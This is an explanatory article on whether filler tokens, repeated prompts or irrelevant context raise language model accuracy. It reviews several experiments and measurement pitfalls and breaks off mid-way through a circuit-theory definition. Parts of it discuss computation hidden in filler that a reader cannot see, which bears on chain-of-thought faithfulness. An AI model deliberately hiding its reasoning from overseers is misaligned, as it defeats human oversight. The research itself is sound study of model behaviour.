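# Whether adversarial or semantically empty context can improve language model performance

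## Background: how a language model uses the text it is given

A language model is a program that continues text, and people put it to work by giving it a question as the text to continue. Researchers have found that some models answer more accurately when the text also contains material that is useless for the question, or even wrong. A simple case comes from Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, who gave models generated arithmetic problems such as this one, where "//" stands for division rounded down to a whole number:

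(77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68))

The models had to answer immediately with a number, without writing out any working. In some runs, Greenblatt added a line below the problem that counted up to 100 ("Filler: 1 2 3 ..."). The counting was irrelevant to the problem, but Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, solved 59% of the problems with the line and 47% without it. The uplift is the rise in accuracy over the same test without the added text, in this case 12 percentage points.

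### Tokens, layers and attention

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, it predicts tokens, which are words or parts of words. Some models also treat spaces as tokens, so counting from 1 to 100 can take more than 100 tokens. Given a string of tokens, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the end of the string and runs the model again, repeating this until the model produces a special token that ends the reply.

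Instructions, examples, question and filler all reach the model as one string, the prompt. Nothing tells the network beforehand which tokens matter.

Most large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it up through a stack of layers. The usual number of layers is 12 to 96 or more, according to Jurafsky and Martin's (2025) chapter on the transformer. The computation can be pictured as a grid with one column for each token position and one row for each layer. A forward pass is one run through this grid from bottom to top. The vector that travels up a column is called the residual stream. Each layer uses this vector to compute an update and adds the update to it, so earlier contents can persist to the top. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that DeepSeek V3, a model with public weights,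 has about 7,000 numbers in its residual stream and some 60 layers.

A layer has two main parts. The feedforward network, often called the MLP, works on each column separately. Attention moves information between columns, and no other part of the transformer does so. At every position i, attention computes three vectors from the residual stream: a query q, a key k and a value v. It then compares the query at position i with the keys at position i and all earlier positions j:

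weight(i, j) = softmax over j ≤ i of ( qᵢ · kⱼ / √d )

output(i) = sum over j ≤ i of weight(i, j) × vⱼ

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and the softmax turns the raw scores into positive weights that add up to one. When a query and a key match well, the weight is large and the value from that position dominates the sum. Because the weights must add up to one, every extra token takes at least a little weight from the others, so even a row of dots changes the numbers inside the model.

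While the model generates a reply, the software stores all keys and values in memory, in the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. What the model computes at an earlier position can affect the answer only through the keys and values stored for that position.

### Why the place of the added text matters

The sums above include only positions up to i, a restriction called causal attention. Without it, the model would have access to the next word during training and would not need to learn to predict it. A mask enforces the restriction by setting the score of every later position to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into a weight of zero.

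Later text therefore cannot change the vectors at earlier positions. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with the unfinished sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". The word "it" refers to the chicken if the sentence continues "was too tired", and to the road if it continues "was too wide". The model computes the vector at "it" without using the ending, so that vector may reflect both meanings. The model can only determine which one is correct at later positions, where the ending is available.

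Brauer and colleagues used the question "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?", whose answer is 74 + 6 = 80. If ten dots and then the word "Answer:" follow the question, the query at each dot can match the keys at "tungsten" and "carbon", and attention can copy information about either element into the dot's residual stream. The dot's column has as many layers as any other, so the model can use them to look up the 74 or the 6. At the position where it must produce the answer, the model can then read the result from the dot's keys and values. A reader can't tell from the dots whether the model has done this.

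None of this can happen if the ten dots come before the question. The model processes them before either element has appeared, so their keys and values would be exactly the same if the question asked how old Mozart was when he died. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, concluded that filler at the beginning of a prompt should therefore not help. On their own tasks, Brauer and colleagues found that filler raised accuracy when it came between the question and the answer, but not when it came before the question.

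Text before the question, however, does affect how the model processes the question. The question's tokens attend to the earlier text, which changes their vectors. Shi, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains*, placed long rows of slashes between the system prompt, the standing instruction that opens a conversation, and the question, and measured higher scores on mathematics tests. Any effect the slashes have must come from changing how the model processes the text that follows, because their own columns contain nothing about the problem.

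Causal attention also affects text that is plainly useful. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested multiple-choice prompts with the question before the answer options and with the question after them. When the options come first, the model processes them before it has seen the question. To address this, they give the whole prompt twice, so that the model can attend to the entire first copy from every position in the second. A full second copy doubles the size of the KV cache and quadruples the arithmetic that attention requires. *PARTREP* (2026) proposes reducing this overhead by repeating only selected tokens, and calls each repeated token a later "echo" of the original.

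### Answering at once and answering step by step

Extra tokens in the prompt add columns to the grid but no layers. Each layer works on the output of the layer below, so a chain of steps that each depend on the previous result must fit into a fixed number of layers. In Greenblatt's sample problem, the model could compute 77 + 56 and −35 × 23 at the same time, in different columns. But the multiplication starts a chain of five steps that must happen in order. The division uses its result, −805, the next multiplication uses −27, the inner subtraction uses 1836, and the outer subtraction uses −1901 to give the answer, 2034.

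A model can get around this limit by writing out its reasoning before it answers, which is called a chain of thought. Once the model has written "−805", that number enters the next forward pass as input to the first layer, so the following step can use all the layers again. Jurafsky and Martin note that developers now train models to write such chains by default.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) compares chain-of-thought answering with two other settings. In the immediate-answer setting, the model must answer straight after the question. In the filler-token setting, a fixed, uninformative sequence such as a row of dots replaces the chain of thought. Comparing filler tokens with immediate answers isolates the effect of the extra positions, since the dots state no intermediate results. Comparing filler tokens with a chain of thought gives an idea of how much the written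 steps themselves contribute.

Most of the work on filler uses the immediate-answer setting as its baseline, because a model that is free to write its own working already has extra tokens. Experimenters have to enforce this setting, and they do so in different ways, so the gains they measure are not quite comparable. Greenblatt instructed the models to give only the number and, for Anthropic's models, also supplied the opening of the reply, "Answer:", so that the number had to come next. Brauer and colleagues used Kimi K2.5, a model whose training includes step-by-step reasoning, and inserted an empty block where the reasoning would normally go. Leviathan and colleagues asked their models not to reason. This is a looser condition because, as Greenblatt points out, a model can still write some text before the answer.

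Prompts in such tests usually also contain few-shot examples, which are a few solved problems placed before the real one. Greenblatt used ten, each laid out as an earlier exchange between a user and the model. Brauer and colleagues used five and put filler in the examples too. The examples don't change the model's weights, only its activations, which are the numbers the network computes during a forward pass. Jurafsky and Martin call this in-context learning and report that examples with wrong answers can still improve a model's performance. Their explanation is that examples mainly show the model what the task is and what form the answer should take, which an incorrect example can do about as well as a correct one.

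### Kinds of added text

Additions differ in what they say, and it is worth keeping four kinds apart.

Empty additions are text with little or no meaningful content, such as dots, slashes, counting, or the mock Latin that printers use as dummy text. Greenblatt tried counting, dots and mock Latin.

Redundant additions repeat what the prompt already contains, usually the question. Like dots, they add no new information, but they let the model process the words of the question again after it has already processed the whole question. To separate the effect of repetition from that of added length, Leviathan and colleagues also tested prompts padded with periods to the length of the repeated prompt. In this matched-compute comparison, both conditions get the same number of tokens, and only the content differs.

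Irrelevant but meaningful additions are ordinary text about something else, such as an encyclopaedia paragraph about a river placed before a question about a tax rule. They arise in practice when a system searches a collection of documents for help with a question and retrieves the wrong ones. Such text counts as semantically empty context, as dots do, because it contains no information about the particular question. However, it also contains names, dates and claims that the model may wrongly use in its answer.

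Adversarial context is false or hostile text that works against the right answer by stating something untrue, threatening or distracting the model, or encouraging it to waste effort. It can come from the person asking the question or, in a multi-agent system, where several models exchange messages to solve a task together, from another model. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* (2024) studies the multi-agent case with two methods, AutoTransform and AutoInject, that put mistakes into an agent's responses. A faulty agent is any agent that makes errors, whether by accident or by design.

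How the experimenter chose the added text matters as much as what it says. If they decide in advance to append "1 2 3 ..." to every problem, the addition contains no information about the problems. A commenter on the LessWrong post *LLMs are mostly not helped by filler tokens* uses this to argue that filler should be neutral at best, because a fixed prefix that is meaningless for all tasks cannot inform the model about any one of them. This is correct about information, but it leaves open whether the extra positions provide something else, such as room to compute.

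The argument fails for text found by search. A search program tries many candidate texts, scores each on sample questions with known answers, and keeps the best. Jurafsky and Martin describe an everyday example, DSPy, which automatically chooses the few-shot examples that most increase the score on a development set, a batch of questions reserved for such tuning. Because the choice depends on the known answers, the chosen text can carry information about the task even if it reads as gibberish. Choosing one candidate out of N conveys at most log₂ N bits, which is 10 bits for the best of 1,024 candidates. A long search that alters a text token by token makes many such choices, so its limit is higher.

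Many experiments fall between the two. Greenblatt tried several lengths of filler on a handful of Anthropic's models, then tested a wider range of models with the length that seemed best. This was a search over only five or six options, including no filler, so the choice could convey fewer than three bits of information. That could slightly inflate the result, but it could not supply the solution to an arithmetic problem.

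### Candidate explanations

Researchers have proposed several reasons why useless or harmful text might raise a model's score, and more than one may apply in the same experiment.

- The extra-computation explanation is that the model does useful work on the question at the positions of the added tokens. Because of causal attention, this can apply only to tokens that come after the relevant part of the question.
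- The activation-shift explanation, which Shi and colleagues put forward, is that added tokens change the size and spread of the model's internal signals without any work on the question taking place at their positions. In their account, fewer values in the first layer's feedforward network stay close to zero.
- Cueing means that the added text changes what the model treats as the task, or as the expected form of the answer. A reader of Greenblatt's post suggested that a model might take the filler prompt as a sign that a correct answer is expected.
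- Renewed checking means that a false or suspicious statement leads the model, or another model in a group, to go back over an answer that would otherwise have stood. *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents* builds such checks in deliberately, by letting agents challenge one another's outputs and by adding an agent that reviews and corrects messages.
- Measurement error means that the model has not become any better at the problems. Chance is one source. For a model that solves about half of 600 problems, the standard error of the score is about two percentage points, and Greenblatt cautions that many of the smaller uplifts could be noise. Testing the same problems with and without the addition, and comparing them one by one, reduces this error. Another source is the format effect, a change in score that comes from how the answer is written, cut off or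 parsed. If a marking program looks for a bare number after "Answer:", it will fail a model that puts the right number in the middle of a sentence, and any added text that makes the model keep to the format will raise the score without improving its arithmetic.

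## Filler text and repeated questions: what happens to accuracy

### The first tests, in 2023

Researchers first tested filler text to find out whether a chain of thought helps because of its content or only because of its length. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) replaced the written reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter assistant model with rows of "..." tokens. The rows ranged from zero tokens to the length of the longest of 100 chains of thought the model had written for the same question. Accuracy did not rise on any of eight multiple-choice tests, and it fell slightly on two of them when the rows were long, perhaps because the model had seen little text of that kind in training.

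However, filler had little room to improve accuracy on most of these tests. Even written reasoning raised accuracy by less than five points on six of the eight and lowered it on another. On the easiest test, the model already scored 96% without reasoning. The exception was AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, where written reasoning raised accuracy by 15 points. AQuA is therefore the most informative of the eight tests, and filler left accuracy there roughly unchanged.

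In tests at Redwood Research the same year, the models wrote the filler themselves, for example by reciting the alphabet before answering. This did not help GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2, and the last two often made mistakes in the filler, such as skipping a number while counting to 20. GPT-4 gained about ten points on GSM8K, a set of school math word problems, and did so again with a second prompt. It showed no clear gain on three other kinds of math problem. A year later, Pfau and colleagues got large gains from filler, but only with transformers they had trained to use it. Among models without such training, GPT-4's gain on GSM8K looked like an exception.

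### Recent models on arithmetic and competition problems

Greenblatt returned to the question in December 2025 with *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, using newer models and harder problems. One problem set, Gen-Arithmetic, has 3,000 computer-generated expressions, each with five to seven operations on whole numbers between −99 and 99. The other, Easy-Comp-Math, has 907 competition problems, about 600 of them from MATHCOUNTS, an American middle-school contest, and most of the rest from Hungarian high-school contests. One problem is to count the ways police can handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs (105). Greenblatt avoided better-known collections because Claude Opus 4.5 could immediately answer 80% to 90% of their problems, whatever their difficulty, which suggests it had memorised them.

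Each model attempted the same problems with and without added text, which was either a line of counting or extra copies of the problem with labels such as "Problem (repeat 2)". A paired t-test compared the two results for each problem.

On the competition problems, Opus 4.5's accuracy rose from 45.2% to 51.0% with filler that counted to 300. If filler made no difference, a gap that large would occur by chance about four times in ten million. Five copies of the problem raised accuracy to 51.2%. On arithmetic, ten copies of the problem raised the same model's accuracy by 13 points, and counting to 100 raised it by 12.

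Small amounts of repetition or filler produce most of the gain. In the full sweep on arithmetic, one extra copy of the question raised Opus 4.5's accuracy from 46.2% to 55.1%, ten copies raised it to 60.4%, and forty copies gave 59.9%. With filler, Opus 4.5 scored 56.5% when counting to 30 and 55.5% when counting to 1,000, which was lower than when counting to 100. GPT-4.1 gained nothing from shorter filler, and counting to 1,000 lowered its accuracy from 15.8% to 11.0%. On the competition problems, the content of the filler made almost no difference to Opus 4.5, which scored 50% with dots and 51% with either counting or mock Latin.

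To test whether the prompt was acting as a cue, Greenblatt varied the sentence telling Opus 4.5 that the filler would give it "extra space to process the problem". With filler, accuracy was still 50.4% when the sentence was removed, and 51.1% when the numbers were described as "distractor tokens". When the prompt mentioned filler but none followed, accuracy was 45.8%, close to the baseline of 45.2%. This model therefore needed the filler itself to improve, and the wording used to describe it hardly mattered.

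Other models differ a great deal. These are some of the arithmetic results, in per cent:

| Model | No addition | Counting to 100 | Ten copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46.8 | 58.7 | 59.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 36.8 | 42.5 | 42.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5 | 12.7 | 13.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 43.2 | 56.8 | 60.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.2 | 31.8 | 68.3 |
| GPT-4o | 15.0 | 14.2 | 14.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15.7 | 14.2 | 13.5 |
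| GPT-5.2 | 25.0 | 26.2 | 33.3 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 16.7 | 18.0 | 17.2 |

Neither filler text nor repeated copies of the question improved the accuracy of GPT-3.5, GPT-4, GPT-4o or GPT-5.1 on either set of problems. Copies helped GPT-5.2, but filler hardly did. The same was true of Qwen3 235B, an open-weight model, on the competition problems, where five copies raised its accuracy from 31.6% to 35.8% and filler raised it only to 32.7%. Copies generally did at least as well as filler, and the difference was greatest among weaker models.

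Gemini 3 Pro's results are the strangest. Its accuracy on arithmetic fell 21 points with counting but rose 15 points with ten copies of the problem. It can benefit from filler, since counting to 300 raised its accuracy on the competition problems from 46.1% to 53.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro gained almost 14 points from the same counting on the same arithmetic problems, which makes it less likely that Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell because the filler numbers interfered with those in the problem. Greenblatt gives no explanation, and without the model's outputs it is hard to tell whether it miscalculated or failed to answer in the required form.

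Claude 3 Opus was the oldest model to show a gain, rising from 19.2% to 21.9% on the competition problems with five copies of each problem. To compare models of different strength, Greenblatt converted scores into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time a strong high-school competitor would need, as estimated by Opus 4.5, for a problem the model has an even chance of solving. Among models that benefited from copies, the horizon grew by a factor of about 1.3, with little variation. This looks more like an ability that a model either has or lacks than one that grows steadily with skill. The benefit from filler emerged more gradually as models improved, then levelled off at about the same size.

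Both sets of problems involve a lot of calculation. Opus 4.5 also improved on word problems that humans find hard for other reasons, but calculation may still be what limits a model that has to answer immediately. These results could mean that filler helps only with arithmetic.

### Repeating the whole prompt

Leviathan and colleagues had tested repetition earlier, in February and March 2025, on seven models and a broader range of tasks, including science questions, general-knowledge examinations, mathematics and two lookup tasks of their own. Three of the tests were multiple-choice, and the models saw these in two formats, with either the question or the options first. This made ten set-ups for each model and 70 comparisons in all. Repeating the prompt significantly improved accuracy in 47 comparisons and significantly reduced it in none.

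They used McNemar's test, which counts only the questions answered correctly in one condition but not the other, and checks whether one condition got more of these right than chance would explain. Their threshold of p < 0.1 is lenient, but chance alone would produce about seven significant results out of 70, and some of those would be drops in accuracy.

One task designed for the study shows how a second copy of the prompt can help. The prompt lists 50 names and then asks, "What's the 25th name?" With a single copy, the model computes the keys and values for the names before it processes the question. In the second copy, the computation at each name can attend to the number 25 in the first copy's question, so the model can identify the right name while processing the list. Repeating the prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy on this task from 21% to 97%. A third copy often brought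 another large gain on this task and the study's other lookup task.

If this explanation is right, a second copy should help most where the original order is bad. The multiple-choice gains were indeed larger with the options first than with the question first. Length alone should not help, and Leviathan and colleagues found no improvement when they padded prompts with periods. Repetition should also matter less when a model writes out its reasoning, because the reasoning often begins by repeating the question. With step-by-step answers, repetition raised accuracy in five comparisons, lowered it in one and made no significant difference in 22.

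*PARTREP* adds a finer test, because it repeats only part of the prompt. The method picks the tokens that the model found hardest to predict, measured by

surprise(tᵢ) = −log P(tᵢ | all earlier tokens),

and appends the top 15% after a line asking the model to pay attention to them. A small trained network estimates the surprise partway through the first pass, which avoids the cost of computing it exactly. On Qwen 2.5-3B, a small open-weight model, full repetition raised the average over seven tests from 66.9% to 68.5%, and repeating only the selected tokens gave 68.3%. So most of the benefit seems to come from a small part of the text, though the line that introduces the tokens may contribute too. Full repetition was not harmless here, as it lowered the score on MMLU, a large general-knowledge examination, from 62.5% to 60.3%.

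*Asking Again and Again* (2024) reports that repeating only the question brought no significant improvement overall, though some models gained up to 6%. The tests covered five models on three reading-comprehension datasets, with the question stated one, three or five times. In reading comprehension, it would help to reread the passage with the question in view, and repeating only the question does not let the model do that.

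Leviathan and colleagues found improvements for every model they tested, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3, but neither of those two gained significantly from copies on Greenblatt's problems. The difference in tasks probably explains this. When a question follows a list of names, any causal model is at a disadvantage because it processes the names before the question, and a second copy removes that disadvantage. An arithmetic expression has no such late instruction, so copying it mostly gives the model more positions at which to work on the same numbers, and weaker models may be unable to use them.

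### Other tasks and other kinds of filler

Brauer and colleagues chose tasks with a clear intermediate step and measured larger gains on open-weight models than Greenblatt did. In the simplest task, the model recalls a fact and adds a number to it, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93. They first removed every fact the model could not reliably state, so a wrong answer suggests that the model had trouble recalling the fact or combining it with the number when it had to answer immediately. DeepSeek V3 solved 54% of these problems without filler and about 72% with 100 to 500 dots, numbers or letters as filler.

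Adding two atomic numbers was harder. DeepSeek V3 went from 21.1% to 24.1%, and Kimi K2, an open-weight model with a trillion parameters, from 27.3% to 35.6%. DeepSeek V3's net gain was only 3 points, but counting turned 135 of its 1,500 answers (9%) from wrong to right, so it must also have turned many from right to wrong. In a third task, the models had to identify a letter in the name of a capital city or chemical element. DeepSeek V3 rose from 61% to 70% and Kimi K2 from 69% to 75%.

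The largest gain came on short systems of equations with invented variable names. A typical problem gives the value of one variable, defines a second in terms of it (for example, double it and subtract 21), and asks for a multiple of the second plus or minus a constant. It also includes irrelevant variables as distractors. Filler raised DeepSeek V3's accuracy from 31.1% to 61.0%, and Kimi K2's, on a slightly easier version, from 18.4% to 36.4%. These problems don't require recalling facts, so filler helps with more than recall.

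On the one-fact task, accuracy was about ten points lower with scrambled numbers or letters as filler than with the same symbols in their usual order. Brauer and colleagues conclude that the filler's content doesn't matter as long as it doesn't disturb the model. Another large model, Qwen 3 480B, improved from 43% to 47% on the letter task but did not improve on addition.

Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) compared types of filler more systematically in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*. They tried 17 kinds, including prime numbers, digits of pi, colours, American states and animal names, and cut each to about the same number of tokens. The three tasks, with 1,000 problems each, were multiplying two four-digit numbers, solving arithmetic problems like Greenblatt's, and counting the variables in a piece of code.

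With ten worked examples in the prompt, almost every kind of filler helped Opus 4.5 and none hurt it. Counting gave the largest gains. All 17 kinds of filler helped Qwen3 235B count variables, but none helped it with arithmetic, and its results on multiplication depended on the kind of filler.

On multiplication, the effect of filler also depended on the number of worked examples. Without examples, random numbers and the digits of pi lowered Qwen3's accuracy. With five or ten, the kinds of filler that had lowered accuracy most gave the best results, and those that had given the best results lowered it. With 100 filler tokens, the standard deviation of the change in accuracy across the 17 kinds fell from 5.2 points without examples to 1.2 points with ten. The average change was under one point in both cases. A researcher who tested only one kind of filler on this model, with one prompt, could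 have reported a clear gain or a clear loss.

Examples that contain filler show the model that an unbroken row of numbers comes before a short answer. Without them, the model has to infer what the row means, and it could easily mistake random digits after a multiplication problem for part of the problem or the answer. This may be why the kind of filler matters so much more without examples, though it does not explain why the ranking reverses.

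The same team then tested 13 models using ten examples and counting to 100 as filler. Opus 4.5 gained 11.2 points on arithmetic and 10.0 on multiplication, and Gemini 3 Flash gained 10.7 on arithmetic. None of the seven open-weight models made a clear gain on arithmetic, but four improved on multiplication by between 3 and 7 points. GPT-5.5 solved 99.8% of the arithmetic problems without filler, so it had almost no room to improve. Several of the smaller changes could be due to chance.

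### When the model writes its own filler

Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy on arithmetic appears to rise from 61.7% to 91.7%, which is the largest gain in this comparison but also the least reliable. Baherwani and colleagues mark it as doubtful because of how they handled answers that did not follow instructions.

For most models, the researchers could supply both the filler and the opening "Answer:", which leaves the model no room to reason in words. The interfaces to Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 don't allow this, so those models can ignore the instruction and write out their working, which they do more often on hard problems. The researchers discarded such answers, which can't be used to measure the effect of filler, but the remaining sample has too many easy problems.

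Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 problems immediately, but writes out its working on the 70 that look hardest. If those 70 are excluded, nearly all of the remaining 30 are problems it can solve, so its score rises from 60% to almost 100% even if the filler has no effect.

When asked to produce counting filler, Opus 4.6 reasoned in words in about 90% of its outputs, and 90.7% of the rest were correct. In another set-up, it reasoned in words in 68% of outputs, and 80.8% of the rest were correct. Judging by the margins of error on the two headline scores, the baseline covers roughly 400 of the 1,000 problems and the score with filler only about 80. Because the two headline scores cover different sets of problems, the difference between them doesn't measure uplift.

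When Opus 4.5 was free to write its own counting, it reasoned in 61% of outputs and scored 67.4% on the rest. With the answer prefix supplied, it reasoned in less than 1% of outputs and scored 57% to 58%, compared with a baseline of 45.8%. Discarding the outputs that contained reasoning had therefore inflated the first score by about ten points, nearly as much as the real gain over the baseline.

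Filler that the model writes itself can still help. Brauer and colleagues let Kimi K2.5 write its own dots or numbers on the systems of equations and kept the 927 of 1,300 attempts that followed the required format. On these, accuracy was 28.7% without filler, 39.2% with 25 dots and 45.8% with counting to 25. Most of the discarded attempts were ones where the model skipped the filler and answered straight away (21% of all attempts) or wrote the wrong number of dots (7%). It reasoned in words in only 1%. When the researchers supplied the filler themselves, no attempts had to be discarded, and accuracy rose about as much as with self-written counting, from 31% to 46%. Discarding attempts therefore probably explains little of the gain.

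### Small models

Greenblatt's results suggest that filler helps only fairly strong models, but Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025) concluded in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* that small models benefit most. They tested models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, without worked examples, and inserted spaces, line breaks, tabs, periods, dashes or padding symbols just before the final "Answer:". On multiple-choice questions, they counted the option letter with the highest probability as the model's answer instead of having it write a reply.

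The smallest model, SmolLM2-1.7B, gained up to 12.4 points. On ARC, a set of school science questions, 64 spaces raised its accuracy from 42.7% to 53.0%. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 78.6% to 81.1% with 128 spaces, and Qwen2.5 32B stayed within about half a point of its 95.2% baseline with up to 1,024. Very long rows of spaces sharply reduced accuracy. With 2,048 spaces, Llama scored 25.7% on ARC, about what guessing among four options would give.

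These figures only weakly support a rule about size. Gemma 3 4B is the second-smallest model, yet adding spaces lowered its MMLU score by two to three points at every length tested, and lowered its ARC score at every length except the shortest. Much of the evidence that filler helps small models therefore depends on SmolLM2. The 12.4-point gain is also the best result across six kinds of filler and several lengths, and picking the best of many noisy results overstates the gain. However, the ten-point rise with plain spaces is too large for that selection alone to explain.

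A higher score on such a test also does not necessarily mean that the model did more computation on the question. Reading the answer from the letter probabilities rules out parsing errors, but a weak model may favour one letter whatever the question is, and anything that disturbs this preference could raise its score. Jang and colleagues examined attention maps, which show how strongly each position draws on the others, for an example that Gemma got right only with filler. The filler positions attended to the question and to the correct option. This is consistent with useful computation at those positions, but attention alone does not establish it.

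They also followed one model, OLMo 2 13B, through its training. For most of the first stage, adding 64 line breaks lowered its accuracy on ARC. Accuracy with filler matched the baseline only late in the second stage, and was about one point above it after instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The model's ability to tolerate or use filler therefore came with more training, which fits Greenblatt's threshold better than an advantage for weak models.

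### Why the results disagree

When two teams gave the same model the same kind of task, their results mostly agreed. On generated arithmetic problems, with ten examples and counting to 100 as filler, Greenblatt measured a rise in Opus 4.5's accuracy from 46.8% to 58.7%, and Baherwani and colleagues measured a rise from 45.8% to 57.0%. Both found gains for Sonnet 4.5 and none for Qwen3 235B. The conflicts between studies must therefore come mainly from differences in what they tested.

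The task makes a large difference even when the model hardly changes. DeepSeek V3 and its successor V3.2 appear in three of the studies:

| Task and model | Source | No filler (%) | Filler (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generated arithmetic, V3 | Greenblatt | 16.7 | 18.0 |
| Competition problems, V3 | Greenblatt | 28.2 | 30.4 |
| One fact plus a number, V3 | Brauer and colleagues | 54 | 72 |
| Two atomic numbers, V3 | Brauer and colleagues | 21.1 | 24.1 |
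| Systems of equations, V3 | Brauer and colleagues | 31.1 | 61.0 |
| Generated arithmetic, V3.2 | Baherwani and colleagues | 34.5 | 32.7 |
| Four-digit multiplication, V3.2 | Baherwani and colleagues | 70.6 | 77.9 |

DeepSeek V3 seems to benefit from filler on the systems of equations but not on the arithmetic expressions in the first row. The systems need only a few small steps once the model has found the right variables, while the arithmetic expressions need five to seven operations, often with larger numbers. It's plausible that filler helps with problems just beyond what a model can do at once, but not with those far beyond it. Qwen3.5 397B fits this pattern. It solved about 1% of the arithmetic problems when the researchers ran it themselves, and no filler changed that. A model that already answers nearly everything correctly also has little room to improve.

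Models with similar baseline accuracy respond differently, so difficulty alone does not explain the effect. On the arithmetic problems of Baherwani and colleagues, Sonnet 4.5 started at 31.5% and gained 8.7 points, while DeepSeek V3.2 started at 34.5% and lost 1.8. Some difference in the models' size, design or training must also matter, but the developers of the models that gain most publish too little about them for us to know which.

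Differences in the prompts may also explain why the results vary. The studies with the clearest gains put filler into their worked examples. Lanham and colleagues replaced a chain of thought with dots but gave no such examples, and the padded prompts of Leviathan and colleagues told the model to ignore the periods. Their null results also come from older models and mostly from tasks that require less calculation. Because the prompts, models and tasks all differ, these studies can't isolate the effect of the prompt. The reversal in Qwen3 shows that worked examples can change the sign of an effect, but the average effect in that model was small either way.

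Changes in output format can produce apparent losses much larger than any of the gains. With ten examples, Qwen3.5 397B solved 90.6% of the multiplication problems without filler and none with filler made of animal names. The score fell because the model abandoned the short answer format and produced very long outputs, not because it had lost the ability to multiply. This happened even when animal names made up only a quarter of the filler. With ellipses or Fibonacci numbers as filler, its score was about a point higher than without filler. The score also depends on how the model is served. Through a commercial service, the same model solved 99.3% of the same problems without filler.

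Formatting could also create a false gain if the baseline score were artificially low and filler restored the proper form of the answer. This is unlikely for Opus 4.5 because both Greenblatt and Baherwani and colleagues supplied the word "Answer:" with and without filler, so the model only had to add a number. Opus 4.5 also improved with several kinds of filler, with different prompt wordings, and on both arithmetic and multiplication. Among the models in these studies, it provides the best evidence that uninformative tokens after a question can make the answer more accurate.

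## How extra tokens can supply extra computation

A filler token has no useful content, but it adds a column to the grid of positions and layers. According to the extra-computation explanation, the model uses that column to work on the question. For this to work, the filler positions must take in information from the question, compute something useful from it and pass the result to the answer position. If any of these steps is missing, the added tokens may still change the score, but for another reason.

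### More columns, the same number of layers

*Think before you speak* (Goyal, Ji and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a gain in width at constant depth. With M dummy tokens after a prompt of K tokens, the model computes K + M vectors in each layer instead of K, but the number of layers stays the same.

To see why the depth doesn't grow, write h(i, ℓ) for the vector at position i after layer ℓ. Each layer computes

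h(i, ℓ) = F( h(1, ℓ−1), h(2, ℓ−1), …, h(i, ℓ−1) )

so a vector depends only on vectors one layer down, at its own position or earlier ones. Information from the question can go straight up a column or pass sideways through many filler columns, but every sideways step also goes up one layer. Any path from the question to the answer therefore crosses L layers, with or without filler. Results in the filler columns also have to be ready early. If a filler column completes a sum at layer 50 of 60, the answer position can first read it at layer 51 and has ten layers left in which to use it. A result that appears only in the top layer of a filler column never reaches the answer.

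Each filler token after a question adds a column that can draw on the whole question. Most of the question's own columns cannot, because causal attention limits each one to the tokens up to its position. In a 30-token question, only the last token and the few that introduce the answer have access to all of it. Adding 100 filler tokens raises the total from about 30 columns to 130, but it raises the number with access to the complete question from a handful to more than 100.

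The amount of arithmetic is easy to estimate. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which, as Brauer and colleagues note, it uses about 37 billion for any one token. For each of these active parameters, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, so 100 filler tokens cost about

2 × 37 billion × 100 = 7.4 trillion operations.

This estimate leaves out the comparisons between positions in attention, which add little when the prompt is short. The 30-token question takes about 2.2 trillion operations, so the filler more than quadruples the total. Yet the longest possible sequence of dependent steps is still about 60 layers. The estimate is also an upper limit on useful work, since the model may use all 7.4 trillion operations to predict the next dot.

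If the model writes 100 tokens of reasoning instead, it does about the same amount of arithmetic, but each token it writes enters the next pass at the bottom layer. Goyal and colleagues put the resulting depth at roughly M × L, which here means 6,000 layers in sequence instead of 60. This takes longer because the model has to write the tokens one after another, while it can process filler supplied by someone else all at once.

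*State over Tokens* (2025) describes written reasoning as the state of a process that continues across separate passes. Filler can't carry such a state because its tokens are the same whatever the model has computed. This is true even when the model writes the filler itself. If "4" is the only permitted continuation of "1 2 3", writing it conveys nothing about the problem. Results stored at earlier positions remain available, but later positions can use them only in layers above the one that produced them.

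### Padding in circuit theory

Theorists have worked out fairly precisely what extra width can achieve when depth is constant. They compare transformers with Boolean circuits, which are networks of logic gates that turn a string of n bits into a yes or no. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output.

The class AC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve when the depth stays constant as n grows and the size grows no faster than some power of n. A gate may take any number of inputs. TC⁰ also allows threshold gates, which output 1 when more than a set number of their inputs are 1. More formally, a problem is in TC⁰ if there are constants c and d and a circuit Cₙ for each input length n ≥ 2 such that

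size(Cₙ) ≤ nᶜ and depth(Cₙ) ≤ d,

and Cₙ gives the right answer for every input of length n.

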